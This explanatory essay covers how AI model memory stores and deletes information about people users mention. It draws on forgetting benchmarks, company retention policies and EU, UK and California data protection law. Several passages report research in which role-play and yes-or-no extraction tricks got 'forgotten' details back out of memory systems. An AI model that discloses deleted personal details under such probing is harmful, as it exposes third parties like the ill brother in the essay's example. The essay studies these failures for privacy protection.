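Suppose Daniel finds out that Maya told her assistant about his illness, and he asks her to undo it. She types "forget everything about Daniel", and the assistant answers that it has. Daniel would take this to mean that nobody can get the information out of the system any more. For that to be true, the deletion has to reach every copy:

| Where a copy can sit | What it might hold |
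|---|---|
| The saved record | "User's brother Daniel is in treatment for bipolar disorder." |
| The original chat | Maya's own words while planning the visit |
| Summaries and profiles | "Close to her brother Daniel, who has bipolar disorder." |
| Search indexes | The embedding that lets the system find the record, often stored with its text |
| Backups | Any of these copies, as of an earlier date |
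| Copies kept for legal or safety reasons | The chat, or a log of the deleted record |

Other copies may be in a connected mailbox, or in a second assistant if Maya moved her memories there. A trained model can hold one too. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but doesn't remove it from models Anthropic has already trained or is training. If Daniel used a legal right to erasure instead of asking Maya, the company would have the same copies to deal with.

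### Why one deletion is rarely enough

Deleting a chat leaves saved memories in place in ChatGPT and in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot. Claude's older memory dropped whatever came from a deleted chat within 24 hours, but topic files have replaced it for most users. Anthropic says entries in these files stay after the user deletes the chat, so Maya has to check the files too.

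If a user deletes only the record, the chat remains, and the system may write the record again from it. ChatGPT can do this when a user turns memory off and on again. OpenAI tells users to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and then to check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Microsoft 365 Copilot removes details it picked up from chat history within seven days, but only once the user has deleted every chat that contained them, which for Maya could mean twenty chats that mention Daniel.

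Asking an assistant to forget something can create another copy of it. If Maya types "forget that Daniel has bipolar disorder", her chat history contains the diagnosis once more. Xie, Wang and colleagues found in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) that a simple search-based memory stored such requests like any other message. Deleting the record on the settings page avoids creating this extra copy.

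### "Forget everything about Daniel"

A request to delete by person requires the system to work out which records are about that person. Maya's store might contain these:

| Record | About her brother? | Sensible action |
|---|---|---|
| "User's brother is in treatment for bipolar disorder." | Yes, if she has only one brother | Delete |
| "Danny arrives on Friday." | Yes, but only if "Danny" is Daniel | Delete |
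| "Daniel in accounts approves user's expenses." | No | Keep |
| "Never mention the treatment to user's parents." | Yes, without naming him | Delete last |
| "User spends Sundays caring for a relative." | Partly | Shorten to "User is busy on Sundays" |

A search for "Daniel" would find only the colleague in accounts. A language model could connect "Danny" and "my brother" to the right person, and could do so more easily if the system had labelled the subject of each record from the start. The order of deletion also matters, because if the system deletes the warning about the parents but misses the diagnosis in another file, Daniel is worse off than before Maya asked.

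The record about Sundays is the hardest case, because it describes Maya's week as well as Daniel's needs. If the system deletes it, the assistant may start booking things on Sundays, but if it stays, someone could combine it with other remarks and work out who needs care and why.

*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such leftovers reveal. The researchers wrote 456 secrets into 15 long invented conversations. The user states each secret outright, and about eight other messages imply it together but not individually. The researchers tested five memory designs with four models. After they deleted the outright statement and everything derived from it, a model given the leftover evidence could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets. When it had to rely on the memory system's own search, it answered only 17% to 77% correctly. An assistant can therefore seem to have forgotten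 a secret that can still be worked out from its stored memories.

The researchers then let the model delete ten more messages, chosen from twenty that a search for the secret had turned up. After this, 39% to 76% of the secrets were still recoverable. Deleting the right three messages would have been enough on average, but the search looked for similar wording, and the messages that revealed a secret often shared only a name with the request. In one case, a user asked the assistant to forget that the company had hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The clean-up found two of the messages that revealed this, but they supported different steps in the reasoning, and a second message supported each step, so the secret could still be inferred. Choosing from fifty messages instead of twenty prevented this in this case.

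Zhang and colleagues designed every secret to leave such a trail, so their figures don't measure how often a remark about a brother leaves one. The result still suggests that a system should look for everything connected to Daniel, including records that never mention his illness.

When Maya says "everything", she may still want to keep his birthday or the fact that bipolar disorder runs in her family. The assistant should list what it found and let her choose what to delete, preferably on the memory page, where the list won't become part of another chat.

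Maya might mention Daniel again next month, and the system could then write a new record. To prevent this, it would need a rule such as "store nothing about Daniel", which is itself a record with his name in it. She would have to decide whether keeping the rule is better than deleting the new record.

### Tests of whether systems forget

*GateMem* (2026) tests assistants shared by several people in fictional hospitals, offices, schools and households. Someone asks the assistant to delete a detail, and later someone tries to get it back. The assistant fails if it reveals, confirms or reconstructs the detail, or if it doesn't say that it has no such memory. Across 763 of these checks, failure rates ranged from about 2% to 69%, depending on the method, the model and the setting. Yes-or-no questions were an easy way to get a deleted detail confirmed, at least from GPT-4o-mini in the hospital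 cases, and a person can ask whether someone is ill without knowing the diagnosis.

Failure rates were lowest when the model received the whole history, including both the detail and the request to delete it. GPT-5.4 failed in 2% to 11% of cases this way. However, the detail stays in the history, and the model reads it every time along with an instruction not to reveal it. The low failure rates are therefore evidence that models can withhold a detail, but anyone else who got hold of the history could still read what it says about Daniel.

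Xie and colleagues designed a stricter test with 50 invented users and 135 requests to forget a fact. Each conversation also had a version without the requests, so a system that had never stored the fact got no credit for forgetting it. After a request, the researchers asked about the fact directly and then tried to extract it with tricks such as role play and guessing. They also checked that the system retained three unrelated facts and could learn a new fact of the same kind. A request counted as honoured only if the system passed all of these checks.

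The researchers tested six memory systems and the whole-history method, each with up to three models. Of the 19 combinations, 16 fulfilled none of the 135 requests, and the best fulfilled two. One wrong answer about an unrelated fact was enough to fail a request, but the separate scores were also poor. When the researchers asked directly, the six memory systems forgot as instructed in only 7% to 41% of cases. When they used the extraction tricks, no combination scored above 36%.

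Most of the systems failed because the request never changed what they had stored. Some had no way to delete in response to a chat message, and one compressed each stretch of conversation into notes and never edited them. Others deleted or withheld too much. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, LangMem deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the whole-history method often answered "I don't have that information" to questions about unrelated facts.

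The hardest requests were to forget a whole category, such as everything medical, or everything from a certain period. None of the six types of request involved forgetting a person. Forgetting a person such as Daniel would probably be at least as hard as forgetting a category, since records about him could fall under health, travel and family.

These results apply to requests typed into a chat and to memory components that developers build into their own products. A delete button in ChatGPT or Claude may reliably remove the chosen record, but users can only delete records they can see. Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT's memory page showed about half of what ChatGPT had stored.

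### Hiding a detail or updating it

Suppression is often what the user wants, and it is easy to reverse. It would suit someone like Del Rosario, whose chatbot had to plan around his divorce but kept bringing it up. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's option for this, "Don't mention this again", reduces future references. That isn't enough for a secret that Maya promised to remove, because the chat remains and the option may not stop every mention of the secret.

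Updating a memory is appropriate when the fact has changed. Without updates, ChatGPT's older saved memories could contradict one another, according to the technology site Thurrott. If Priya recommends Maya for promotion, replacing the old suspicion is fairer than keeping both records.

But updating can leave the old fact behind. When users in the tests by Xie and colleagues replaced a fact, every system with either of the two stronger models gave the new value at least 62% of the time. The old value was still in memory, though, and no system withheld it in more than 31% of attempts to extract it. Some products also save earlier versions on purpose. ChatGPT keeps a version history of saved memories on some plans, which helps a user undo a bad rewrite but preserves what the rewrite removed. Even a perfect update could be a problem for Daniel, since "Daniel has recovered" reveals that he was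 ill.

### How long the companies keep copies

OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* and the retention pages of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft give these periods:

| Product | Chats | Remembered details | Copies that last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Kept until the user deletes them, then gone within 30 days | Saved memories stay until deleted; logs of deleted ones last up to 30 days | Chats already separated from the account, or needed for security or legal reasons |
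| Claude | Gone from storage within 30 days of deletion | Topic files stay until deleted | Flagged chats, 2 years; safety scores, 7 years; de-identified training data and feedback, 5 years |
| Gemini | Deleted automatically after 18 months by default, or earlier by the user | Editable in the memory summary | Chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Deletable by the user | Saved memories stay until deleted; details from chat history go within 7 days of deleting all their sources | Legal and compliance copies depend on the employer's settings |

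Temporary chats leave copies too. Google keeps them for 72 hours, partly in case a system fails, and OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety reasons, according to *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

Turning memory off does not reliably delete what an assistant remembers. In Microsoft's consumer Copilot, turning memory off used to erase saved memories, but in the version available since August 18, 2026, Microsoft keeps them until the user deletes them.

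The exceptions for old copies protect Maya better than Daniel. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This hides who typed them, but the text could still contain Daniel's full name unless Google also removes the names of people the user mentioned.

If Maya uses Copilot through a work account, her employer's administrators can also search, export and delete its memories, which Microsoft stores in a hidden folder of her mailbox. A company search could therefore turn up her suspicion about Priya, who works there too. As of May 2026, a company rule that deletes Copilot chats after three months would not delete the memories made from them.

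### Deleting without being asked

Users rarely clean up their assistant's memory, so much of what it holds about other people will stay unless the system removes it. One proposal, *FSFM* (2026), lets an assistant's memories decay along a forgetting curve, as human memories do, and argues that forgetting can improve efficiency, security and the quality of what remains. Fading works well for trivia, but how often a person comes up is a bad guide to what the assistant should keep about them. Leo's allergy might matter once a year, while a user may mention an ex-partner every day for months after a breakup.

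**After a breakup.** Suppose a woman tells her assistant that she and her boyfriend, Sam, have separated. The assistant has stored details about his antidepressants, his debts and his father's drinking. Sam told her these things as her partner and would probably want them deleted, and she has little use for them now. If they have children, though, she still needs his work shifts to plan who collects them from school. The couple might also get back together, so the assistant could immediately stop mentioning Sam, then ask her some weeks later what to delete.

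Automatic deletion would be dangerous if Sam had abused her. She may need her record most just after leaving, when a court is deciding who the children will live with. A system could try to delete only what Sam confided and keep the record of what he did to her. This would often work, but a threat to kill himself if she left is both a confidence and something he did to her. When the system can't tell which it is, it should keep the record and ask her whether to delete it, because she can still delete it later but can't recover it once it's gone.

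Deletion controls can also help an abuser. If Sam knows her passcode, he can erase the record. Anthropic warns that a memory reset is permanent, and OpenAI won't restore a deleted chat, even though its systems may hold a copy for another 30 days. A short recovery period would protect her from this, but it would delay the removal of Daniel's diagnosis by the same number of days. She is safer if she keeps a copy outside the assistant.

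**After a death.** A man whose mother has died may value the assistant's records of her recipes and favourite phrases more than he did while she was alive, since he can no longer ask her about them. Her medical history may also matter for his own health. Deleting these records because she has died would hurt him without benefiting her. The assistant should keep them and record her death, so that it doesn't suggest he phone her.

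Information about someone who has died can also concern people who are still alive. Suppose a user's mother told him before she died that his sister has a different father. The secret is also about his sister, who may not know. His wish to keep his mother's words is a good reason to preserve a letter or a recipe, but a weaker reason for an assistant to remember this fact, which might then come up in a family email.

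If Maya doesn't mention a former colleague's illness for two years, she probably no longer needs the record. Even if she hasn't mentioned Leo in that time, she may still need the record about him, because she may just not have cooked for him. A system could delete old sensitive details after giving notice, but keep the ones that protect somebody from harm.

The case for deletion is stronger when the user stops using the account. If Maya dies, nobody will use or correct her records, but Daniel's diagnosis may stay in her account. Gemini would eventually delete her chats by default, while ChatGPT keeps chats until the user deletes them. Her family might want to save the account, as the man in the example wants to save his mother's recipes. But if the company gave Maya's parents access, they could read what Daniel had asked her not to tell them.

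## What legal rights a mentioned person has

If Maya won't delete what her assistant remembers about Daniel, he could ask the company instead. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives rights to the person whom information describes, no matter who supplied it. In the EU, Daniel would therefore have rights even though he never signed up for anything and the record is in somebody else's account. It is less clear how much those rights would help him, because the closest court cases concern a classified advert, an exam script and comments from the former shareholders of a failed bank.

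Suppose that Maya, Daniel, Priya and Leo all live in the EU.

### The household exemption

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's purely personal or household activity (Article 2(2)(c)). Recital 18, part of the law's explanatory introduction, gives private correspondence, address lists and some social networking as examples. Without this exemption, Maya would need a legal justification for mentioning Daniel's illness in an email to her husband.

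The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reads the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church worker had published web pages about her parish colleagues, mentioning that one had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The court held that the exemption doesn't cover pages open to anyone on the internet, and that the mention of the injury was health data. In *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014), it held that the exemption didn't cover a Czech man's home security camera that also filmed the street, although his wish to protect his home could still justify the filming.

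Maya published nothing and filmed nobody, so neither case is much like hers. *The Expanding Scope of the Data Protection Directive* (2016) criticises the Ryneš judgment for relying on physical space, which is indeed a poor guide when Maya types a message in her kitchen and a company stores it in a data centre. Her question about the visit home is probably as private as a letter. Her remark about Priya is harder to classify, because Recital 18 limits the exemption to activity with no connection to work or business, and Maya was writing a self-assessment for her employer.

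It is settled that the company isn't exempt, whether or not Maya is. The exemption covers only individuals, and Recital 18 adds that the GDPR applies to businesses that provide the means for people's personal activities.

### Who has to answer for the record

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how personal data are processed. A processor only handles data on a controller's behalf. A company could argue that it is only Maya's processor, because she decides what to type and it stores the result for her. If that were right, hardly anyone would owe Daniel those duties, because Maya is exempt.

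The court made this argument harder to make in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), known as *Russmedia*. Somebody placed an advert on a Romanian marketplace falsely offering a woman's sexual services, with her photos and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that the marketplace was a controller of the information in the advert, even though a user wrote it. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, quotes the test, under which anyone who "exerts influence over the processing of such data, for his or her own purposes" may be a controller. The marketplace's terms let it reuse, change and pass on whatever users posted. Woods thinks many other services could meet the test, though it is unclear how many of the court's reasons have to apply.

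The test seems to fit assistant memory. The company designs the extraction step, and its system usually selects what to save without the user asking. OpenAI also serves its own purposes when it trains later models on users' chats and memories.

The duties the court imposed in *Russmedia* apply less well to an assistant's memory. The marketplace had to look for sensitive data before publishing an advert and check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse to publish without that person's explicit consent or another legal exception. The marketplace also had to try to stop other sites from copying such adverts. These duties address the danger of showing something to the whole internet, whereas an assistant normally shows a memory record only to Maya. *Russmedia* alone is weak support for the conclusion that an assistant must ask for Daniel's consent before saving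 a private note.

A closer case is the Irish data protection regulator's 2021 decision on WhatsApp. When users shared their address books, WhatsApp also received the phone numbers of people who didn't use the app. It converted these numbers into codes and stored them with the details of the users who had supplied them, so that it could tell those users when a contact joined. The regulator rejected WhatsApp's argument that it was only processing this data on its users' behalf. After the board of European regulators intervened, the Irish regulator also treated the codes as personal data. It fined WhatsApp €225 million, including €75 million for failing to inform people who didn't use the app.

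In the WhatsApp case, as with Daniel, a friend or relative had supplied the information privately and the person concerned had no account. But a phone number usually belongs to one person, and WhatsApp kept the codes to recognise that person later. A record about "brother Daniel" contains more about him but is harder to match to a stranger who writes in. WhatsApp also challenged the outcome in court, so the decision has less authority than a judgment.

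With a workplace account, the employer is usually the controller and the AI company is its processor. Priya would then have to send her request to the employer she shares with Maya.

### Whose information the record is

The GDPR protects information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his script. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. It explained that an opinion counts if its content, purpose or effect links it to a particular person. The note "User thinks her manager, Priya, is blocking her promotion" is therefore Priya's personal data, even though it reports someone else's opinion.

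It is Maya's personal data too. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, concerned a European agency that had asked a failed bank's shareholders and creditors for comments and sent some of the comments to the auditing company Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The court held that a personal opinion is necessarily closely linked to the person who holds it. Neither judgment decides what happens when the author and the subject of a private opinion want different things. An examiner writes comments to assess a candidate who knows they exist, whereas Maya wasn't assessing Priya for anyone and Priya doesn't know the opinion exists.

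*EDPS v SRB* also affects records that use roles instead of names. The court held that coded information isn't personal data for everyone in every case, because a recipient may have no way to identify the people behind the codes. But the controller's duty to inform people depends on whether it could identify them when it collected the information. The agency could, because it had received the comments from the people who wrote them.

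An AI company has less identifying information, since it may never have received Daniel's surname. But it has Maya's account details and usually her original chat, so it could probably work out who "user's brother" is. A record about "a friend" with a nut allergy might not identify anyone. Using roles instead of names may take some records, but not all, outside the GDPR.

### Whether the company may keep it

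A controller needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. The company's contract with Maya doesn't justify keeping information about Daniel, who isn't a party to it. He hasn't consented either, so the main remaining ground is legitimate interests. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* explains that the controller has to show that it pursues a defined interest, that the processing is necessary for that interest, and that the other person's rights don't override it. The interest can be someone else's, so the company may rely on Maya's interest in getting good advice.

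Necessity may be the hardest condition for Priya's record to meet, because a note of Maya's worry would usually be enough unless Maya is preparing a formal complaint.

Article 9 also prohibits processing health information without a specific exception, such as explicit consent, a legal claim, or the need to save the life of someone who can't consent. None of these covers Daniel's diagnosis. Leo's allergy is the record most worth keeping, but on a strict reading the law would forbid it unless he explicitly agreed. The court has interpreted the sensitive categories broadly. Woods notes that the claim about the woman's sex life in *Russmedia* was sensitive data whether or not it was true. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the court held that publishing a partner's name could also count, because it can reveal someone's sexual orientation. By that reasoning, remarks that let a reader infer Nora's pregnancy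 might also be health data.

AI companies could point to a 2019 judgment on search engines, *GC and Others*. The court applied Article 9 to search engines only within the limits of their role, so in practice they had to check a result when someone complained, not screen the whole web in advance. A similar rule would let an assistant keep a record of Leo's allergy unless he objected. But a search engine links to pages that other people wrote, while a memory system writes the record itself. The comparison therefore works better for Maya's stored chats than for the notes the system makes from them, though the question is not settled.

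Article 10 could cause a worse problem for the woman whose partner pushed her. It mostly limits the use of information about criminal offences to public authorities, unless another law allows it. Whether her account of the assault counts as such information is debatable, because no court has considered the assault. If it does count, the company might have no clear right to store it. A note in her own diary would fall under the household exemption.

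### Telling people that a record exists

When a controller gets information about a person from someone else, Article 14 requires it to tell that person what it holds, why, and where the information came from, normally within a month. If companies followed this literally, they would notify Daniel soon after Maya planned her visit.

Companies have a good reason not to notify the people users mention. Article 14 makes an exception where informing someone would be impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or would seriously impair the purpose of the processing. The company often has no address for Daniel, and finding one would mean collecting more information about him. Notifying Priya would also defeat the purpose of a private assistant.

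A controller that relies on the exception must protect people's interests in other ways, including by making the information public. The Irish regulator wanted WhatsApp to publish an explanation that people without accounts could easily find. An AI company could publish a page for people who don't use its assistant, explaining what it may store about them and how to object. Google's sentence about processing "personal data about others" is a small step towards this. Daniel could learn from such a page that records like his can exist, but he would still have to guess that Maya had mentioned him.

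### Asking for a copy

Under Article 15, Daniel can ask the company whether it processes information about him. He can also ask for a copy of that information and any available details about where it came from. The company has a month to respond, or three for complex requests.

Under Article 15(4), the copy must not adversely affect other people's rights and freedoms, which clearly include Maya's privacy. But Recital 63 adds that this shouldn't lead the company to refuse all information, so it should look for a part it can release. *Nowak*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, distinguishes access to data from access to documents, so the company might be able to give Daniel the facts about him without Maya's chat. Leaving out the chat would do little to hide that Maya was the source if she is the only person he told, and even confirming to Priya that a record exists could expose Maya.

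The company also has to find the right records. *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, covers a complaint by someone who asked OpenAI in June 2023 for any of their personal data it had used in training. Sixteen months later, after the commission stepped in, OpenAI supplied a copy of the data it held. It explained that its training data is not indexed by person. It could search for a verified identifier such as an email address, and had found no match for the complainant's, but such a search would miss other mentions of them.

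That answer wouldn't be enough for assistant memory. Because this memory is stored in searchable form, Loomba and Leong expect the usual duties of access, correction and deletion to apply. However, the store is organised by user, and searching every account for "Daniel" would return a vast number of unrelated people with that name.

Under Article 11, a controller that can show it isn't able to identify someone doesn't have to collect more information just to answer a request. The rights of access, correction and erasure then don't apply, unless the person provides details that make identification possible. Daniel could give Maya's name and the email address she uses for her account. He would also have to show that he is the brother in the record, and a passport proves his name but not that he is Maya's brother.

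### Correcting, objecting and erasing

Article 16 lets people have inaccurate information corrected. Nowak couldn't have used it to improve his exam answers, because wrong answers accurately show what a candidate knew that day. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak* adds that the answers don't become inaccurate when the candidate's knowledge later changes.

Priya's options depend on how the system worded the record. If it recorded that on 14 October Maya thought Priya was blocking her promotion, the record is accurate even if Maya was mistaken, and Priya could at most ask to add a statement of her own. If it recorded "Priya is blocking her promotion", Priya can argue that this is false and demand a correction, though she would still need evidence. While the company checks, Article 18 entitles her to have the record restricted, which means the company may store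 it but mostly not use it.

She could also object under Article 21, which applies when the company relies on legitimate interests, by giving reasons related to her own situation. The company must then stop processing her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim. The burden of proof is on the company, which knows little about either woman. A useful response might be to keep the record of Maya's worry and delete the accusation.

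Daniel's best option is the right to erasure under Article 17. It applies when the processing is unlawful, and the company would struggle to find an exception in Article 9 that allows it to process his diagnosis. The company would also have to erase copies of the data, which is technically difficult.

A dispute over a church register suggests that hiding a detail may not be enough. A man who had left the Catholic Church asked the Diocese of Ghent to erase him from its baptismal records, and it crossed out his details but left them readable. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Laila Medina, an Advocate General who advises the court, said that someone who objects to the continued use of such data may seek erasure. The church could still keep the data if it showed compelling grounds. Her opinion isn't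 binding, and a baptismal register is a formal record of the man himself rather than a relative's notes. But an assistant that still holds Daniel's diagnosis and only avoids mentioning it is doing much the same as the diocese, which kept the details it crossed out.

The right to erasure has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims. These should stop the violent partner from using Article 17 to delete the woman's account of what he did. They might also protect Maya's opinion of Priya, although it is harder to see why Maya's freedom to hold an opinion requires a company to remember it.

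### The companies' request forms

OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains the form people can use to ask OpenAI to stop showing information about them. They don't need an account to use it. OpenAI weighs how sensitive and current the information is against freedom of expression and the public interest, among other things.

The form covers ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI says the personal information in them comes from the public internet, through training or a web search, and doesn't mention other users' memories as a source. It isn't clear whether a successful request would stop ChatGPT from discussing Daniel with Maya, and OpenAI doesn't promise to delete anything from her account.

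The form also asks for links to the chats that mention Daniel, which he is unlikely to have because the chats are in Maya's account. Priya would have a further problem, since OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence a person sends and can't investigate disputed facts.

Other companies' forms had a similar focus in 2025. Google accepted requests to correct personal information in Gemini's answers, and Meta had a form about information from third parties that it used to develop its AI. Daniel doesn't have to use a form, because the GDPR doesn't require one. He can write to the company, name Maya's account, and ask for erasure under Article 17. The company would have to reply, even if it refused the request.

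### Britain and California

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, so Daniel would have broadly the same rights there. California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, gives rights to any resident, including people who have never been a company's customers. But those rights are narrower than the GDPR's in the areas that matter most to Daniel.

| | EU | UK | California |
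|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Information about the person, from any source, with exceptions | Broadly the same | Only information that the business collected from the person asking |
| Correction | Inaccurate information about the person | The same | Inaccurate information that the business maintains about the person |
| Protection for the user who supplied it | A copy must not harm other people's rights | The company may withhold what would identify somebody else as the source, unless they agree or disclosure is reasonable | Requests don't extend to information kept on behalf of another person |

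Because Maya supplied Daniel's diagnosis, he has no right in California to have it deleted. The right to correct looks more promising for Priya because it also covers information from sources other than the person it describes. Loomba and Leong point out that the law covers inferences a business uses to profile someone, too. But if a company keeps a memory on Maya's behalf, neither Priya nor Daniel can correct it or demand a copy, so these rights again depend on whose purposes the memory serves. Daniel could argue that a company that also trains its models on memories keeps them partly for itself. The opposite argument is at least as natural, since the records exist to help Maya and she can delete them.

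California also runs a service that lets residents ask all registered data brokers to delete their information. It covers businesses that sell information about people they have no direct relationship with. An assistant that keeps notes for its user doesn't sell such information.

The British rule on sources is the clearest protection for someone like Maya, because it covers information that reveals who supplied a fact, as well as facts about that person. Since 2025, UK law has stated that a company only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search. *Ryneš* and *Nowak* still count as precedent in the UK. But Woods explains that UK courts don't have to follow EU judgments issued after 2020, so they could reach a different result from *Russmedia* or *EDPS v SRB*.

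### What regulators have told companies

Regulators have started to address memory in guidance on AI agents. Spain's data protection authority published 81 pages of such guidance on 18 February 2026, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. The authority distinguishes short-term context, long-term stores and technical logs, and wants clear rules on what an agent may store, why and for how long, according to Inside Privacy, another legal blog. It treats keeping a lot of data "just in case" as a risk. The law firm Linklaters adds that controllers remain responsible for what their agents do.

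This guidance would favour deleting Daniel's diagnosis after the visit unless Maya still needed it. But it is advice to companies and doesn't give him a new right.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the report isn't formal guidance, but it warns that inaccurate information in a system's memory can have a significant effect. The ICO itself recognises that third parties, as well as users, may suffer when an agent does something unexpected. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO considers the personal information agents process to be fully subject to UK data protection law, and that the accuracy required may depend on the risk of harm. On that approach, a company should take more care over an accusation against Priya than over her taste in coffee.

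### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. The member states rejected the narrower definition when they agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They want to add an Article 25a on coded data instead. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) describes the article as reflecting *EDPS v SRB*, so a record about "user's brother" could still be personal data for the company that holds Maya's account.

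Another proposal, Article 88 bis, matters more for mentioned people. It would recognise that a company may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. According to European Law Blog's analysis of a 2 October draft, "operation" covers users' prompts, including any information about third parties. On that reading, it would include Maya's remark about Priya.

In *AI*, the privacy campaign group noyb argues that this would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including data about people who have never been an AI company's customers. European Law Blog takes a more moderate view. A company would formally still have to show that it needs the information and that the other person's rights don't outweigh its interest, but regulators may apply the rest of the test less strictly if the law has already declared the interest legitimate. Priya would keep her right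 to object, but her objection might be less likely to succeed.

The package also includes a new exception for some sensitive data in AI systems. In the draft that European Law Blog examined, the exception doesn't cover data that someone provides while using the system. Daniel's diagnosis and Leo's allergy both reached the assistant that way, so the exception wouldn't help the company keep them.

The Commission also wanted to relax the duty to inform people in some low-risk situations, but this would amend Article 13, which covers information collected from the person concerned. In June 2026, a joint draft from two European Parliament committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In late November, the member states were still waiting for Parliament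 to adopt its position before negotiations could begin, so for now Daniel and Priya would have to rely on the current GDPR.

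## Giving a mentioned person a say without exposing the user

EU law gives Priya rights over the note that she is blocking Maya's promotion, but she can't use them until she knows about it. Every step towards that creates a problem for somebody:

1. Someone has to tell Priya that the record exists. She then knows that a person in her life has been discussing her with an assistant, and she could probably guess who, because few people have a reason to complain about her promotion decisions.
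2. The company has to find the record, which means searching other users' private memories, including those of people who have never met her.
3. Priya has to show which Priya she is. She would have to name her employer, her team and probably Maya, which gives the company more information about both women than it had before.
4. The company has to answer. If it says "no" when it has nothing and declines to comment when it has something, people will soon work out what a refusal means. To protect Maya, it has to give everyone the same answer, which tells Priya nothing.

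The risk to Maya is realistic. Chen and colleagues note that in research on shared accounts, private prompts about a disagreement were later used in a confrontation between the people involved.

### Phone numbers and email addresses

Address books are an easier case, because each entry usually contains a phone number or email address that identifies one person. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Address Books’ (Interdependent) Privacy Issues*, tested whether people can find out what other users' address books contain about them. Two of the researchers opened accounts with Gmail, Outlook, Proton, Yahoo and GMX and saved each other's addresses. Four of the services let them download their own data, which included their own address books but never the entry the other researcher had made about them.

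They then asked the companies only how many users' address books contained their own email addresses. None gave a number. GMX replied that it wasn't the controller of its customers' address books. Google replied that it couldn't verify addresses unconnected to its services, and that answering might harm other people's rights. The test was tiny, but it suggests that companies can decline to give even a count. The researchers thought Google probably owed people an answer, though they accepted that access conflicts with users' privacy.

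Meta has done more for people who never joined its services. They can enter a phone number or email address, and according to Gizmodo's *Don’t Use Facebook?* (2022), Meta searches Facebook, Messenger and Instagram for it, deletes it, and stops users from uploading it again. The tool has existed since at least May 2022, but The Hacker News (2022) found it buried in a help page about "Friending". Malwarebytes' *How to delete your email and phone number from Facebook* (2022) says people must make a separate request for each mobile number, landline or email address. Fox News reports that Meta has to keep a copy of a number on a block list to stop it from being uploaded again.

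The tool barely exposes the user who uploaded the number. A "yes" means only that somebody had the number in their phone, and for most people that could be any of dozens of friends. Software can also match a number exactly without reading anything else.

A simple block list would miss a sentence that calls Daniel "my brother", and confirming that the company has his diagnosis would point to Maya as the source. Without Daniel, Maya's question about the visit may also make no sense, whereas an address book still works after one number is removed.

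Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues propose a more flexible version for address books. A man named John proves that he owns a phone number by entering a code sent to it, then chooses which of his details the company may not process. He might block his birthday but not his job title. His friend Alice can still keep the birthday on her own phone. The company either doesn't copy it to its servers or stores it with encryption that only Alice's devices can undo.

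They consider personal notes especially difficult, because John would be reading Alice's own words. For ordinary fields, they suggest telling him only that two users have stored his birthday, not who they are. But if Daniel were told that one user had stored something about him, he would know it was Maya.

### Cameras and microphones

In 2021, a UK court sided with Mary Fairhurst, whose neighbour's Ring cameras captured images and sound from her property. People near a smart-home camera can at least see it, but Priya has no comparable sign that an assistant has stored information about her.

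Manufacturers offer bystanders little even when the devices are visible. Liu and colleagues checked whether the privacy policies of 20 camera and doorbell brands gave bystanders practical notice and a way to object or seek redress. None fully did, eight partly did, and twelve didn't at all. EZVIZ has its customers guarantee that they have approval from anyone else whose information they submit.

Researchers have built filters that remove voices other than the device owner's, and a headset system that crops images before uploading them. The headset system asks the user to confirm the upload but doesn't ask bystanders. According to Chen and colleagues, real-time consent and opt-outs for bystanders are still only proposals. These filters work because the owner rarely needs information about a stranger in the background, but Maya is asking about Daniel, so her assistant needs information about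 him.

### Five ways to give someone a say

From weakest to strongest, a company could offer the following:

| Form | What it requires | Whom it helps | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | A public page | Everyone, a little | A company could publish it and do nothing else |
| Request not to be remembered | A way to recognise the person in future remarks | Daniel, if the matching works | A violent man could make his victim's assistant forget him |
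| Right to add a reply | Usually, showing the person what the record says | Priya | A harasser could put his own words into someone's assistant |
| Correction | Evidence, and somebody to judge it | People with a provable complaint | Someone could dispute a true account to get it removed |
| Veto | The person's agreement before anything is stored | Daniel most of all | Anyone with something to hide could silence the user |

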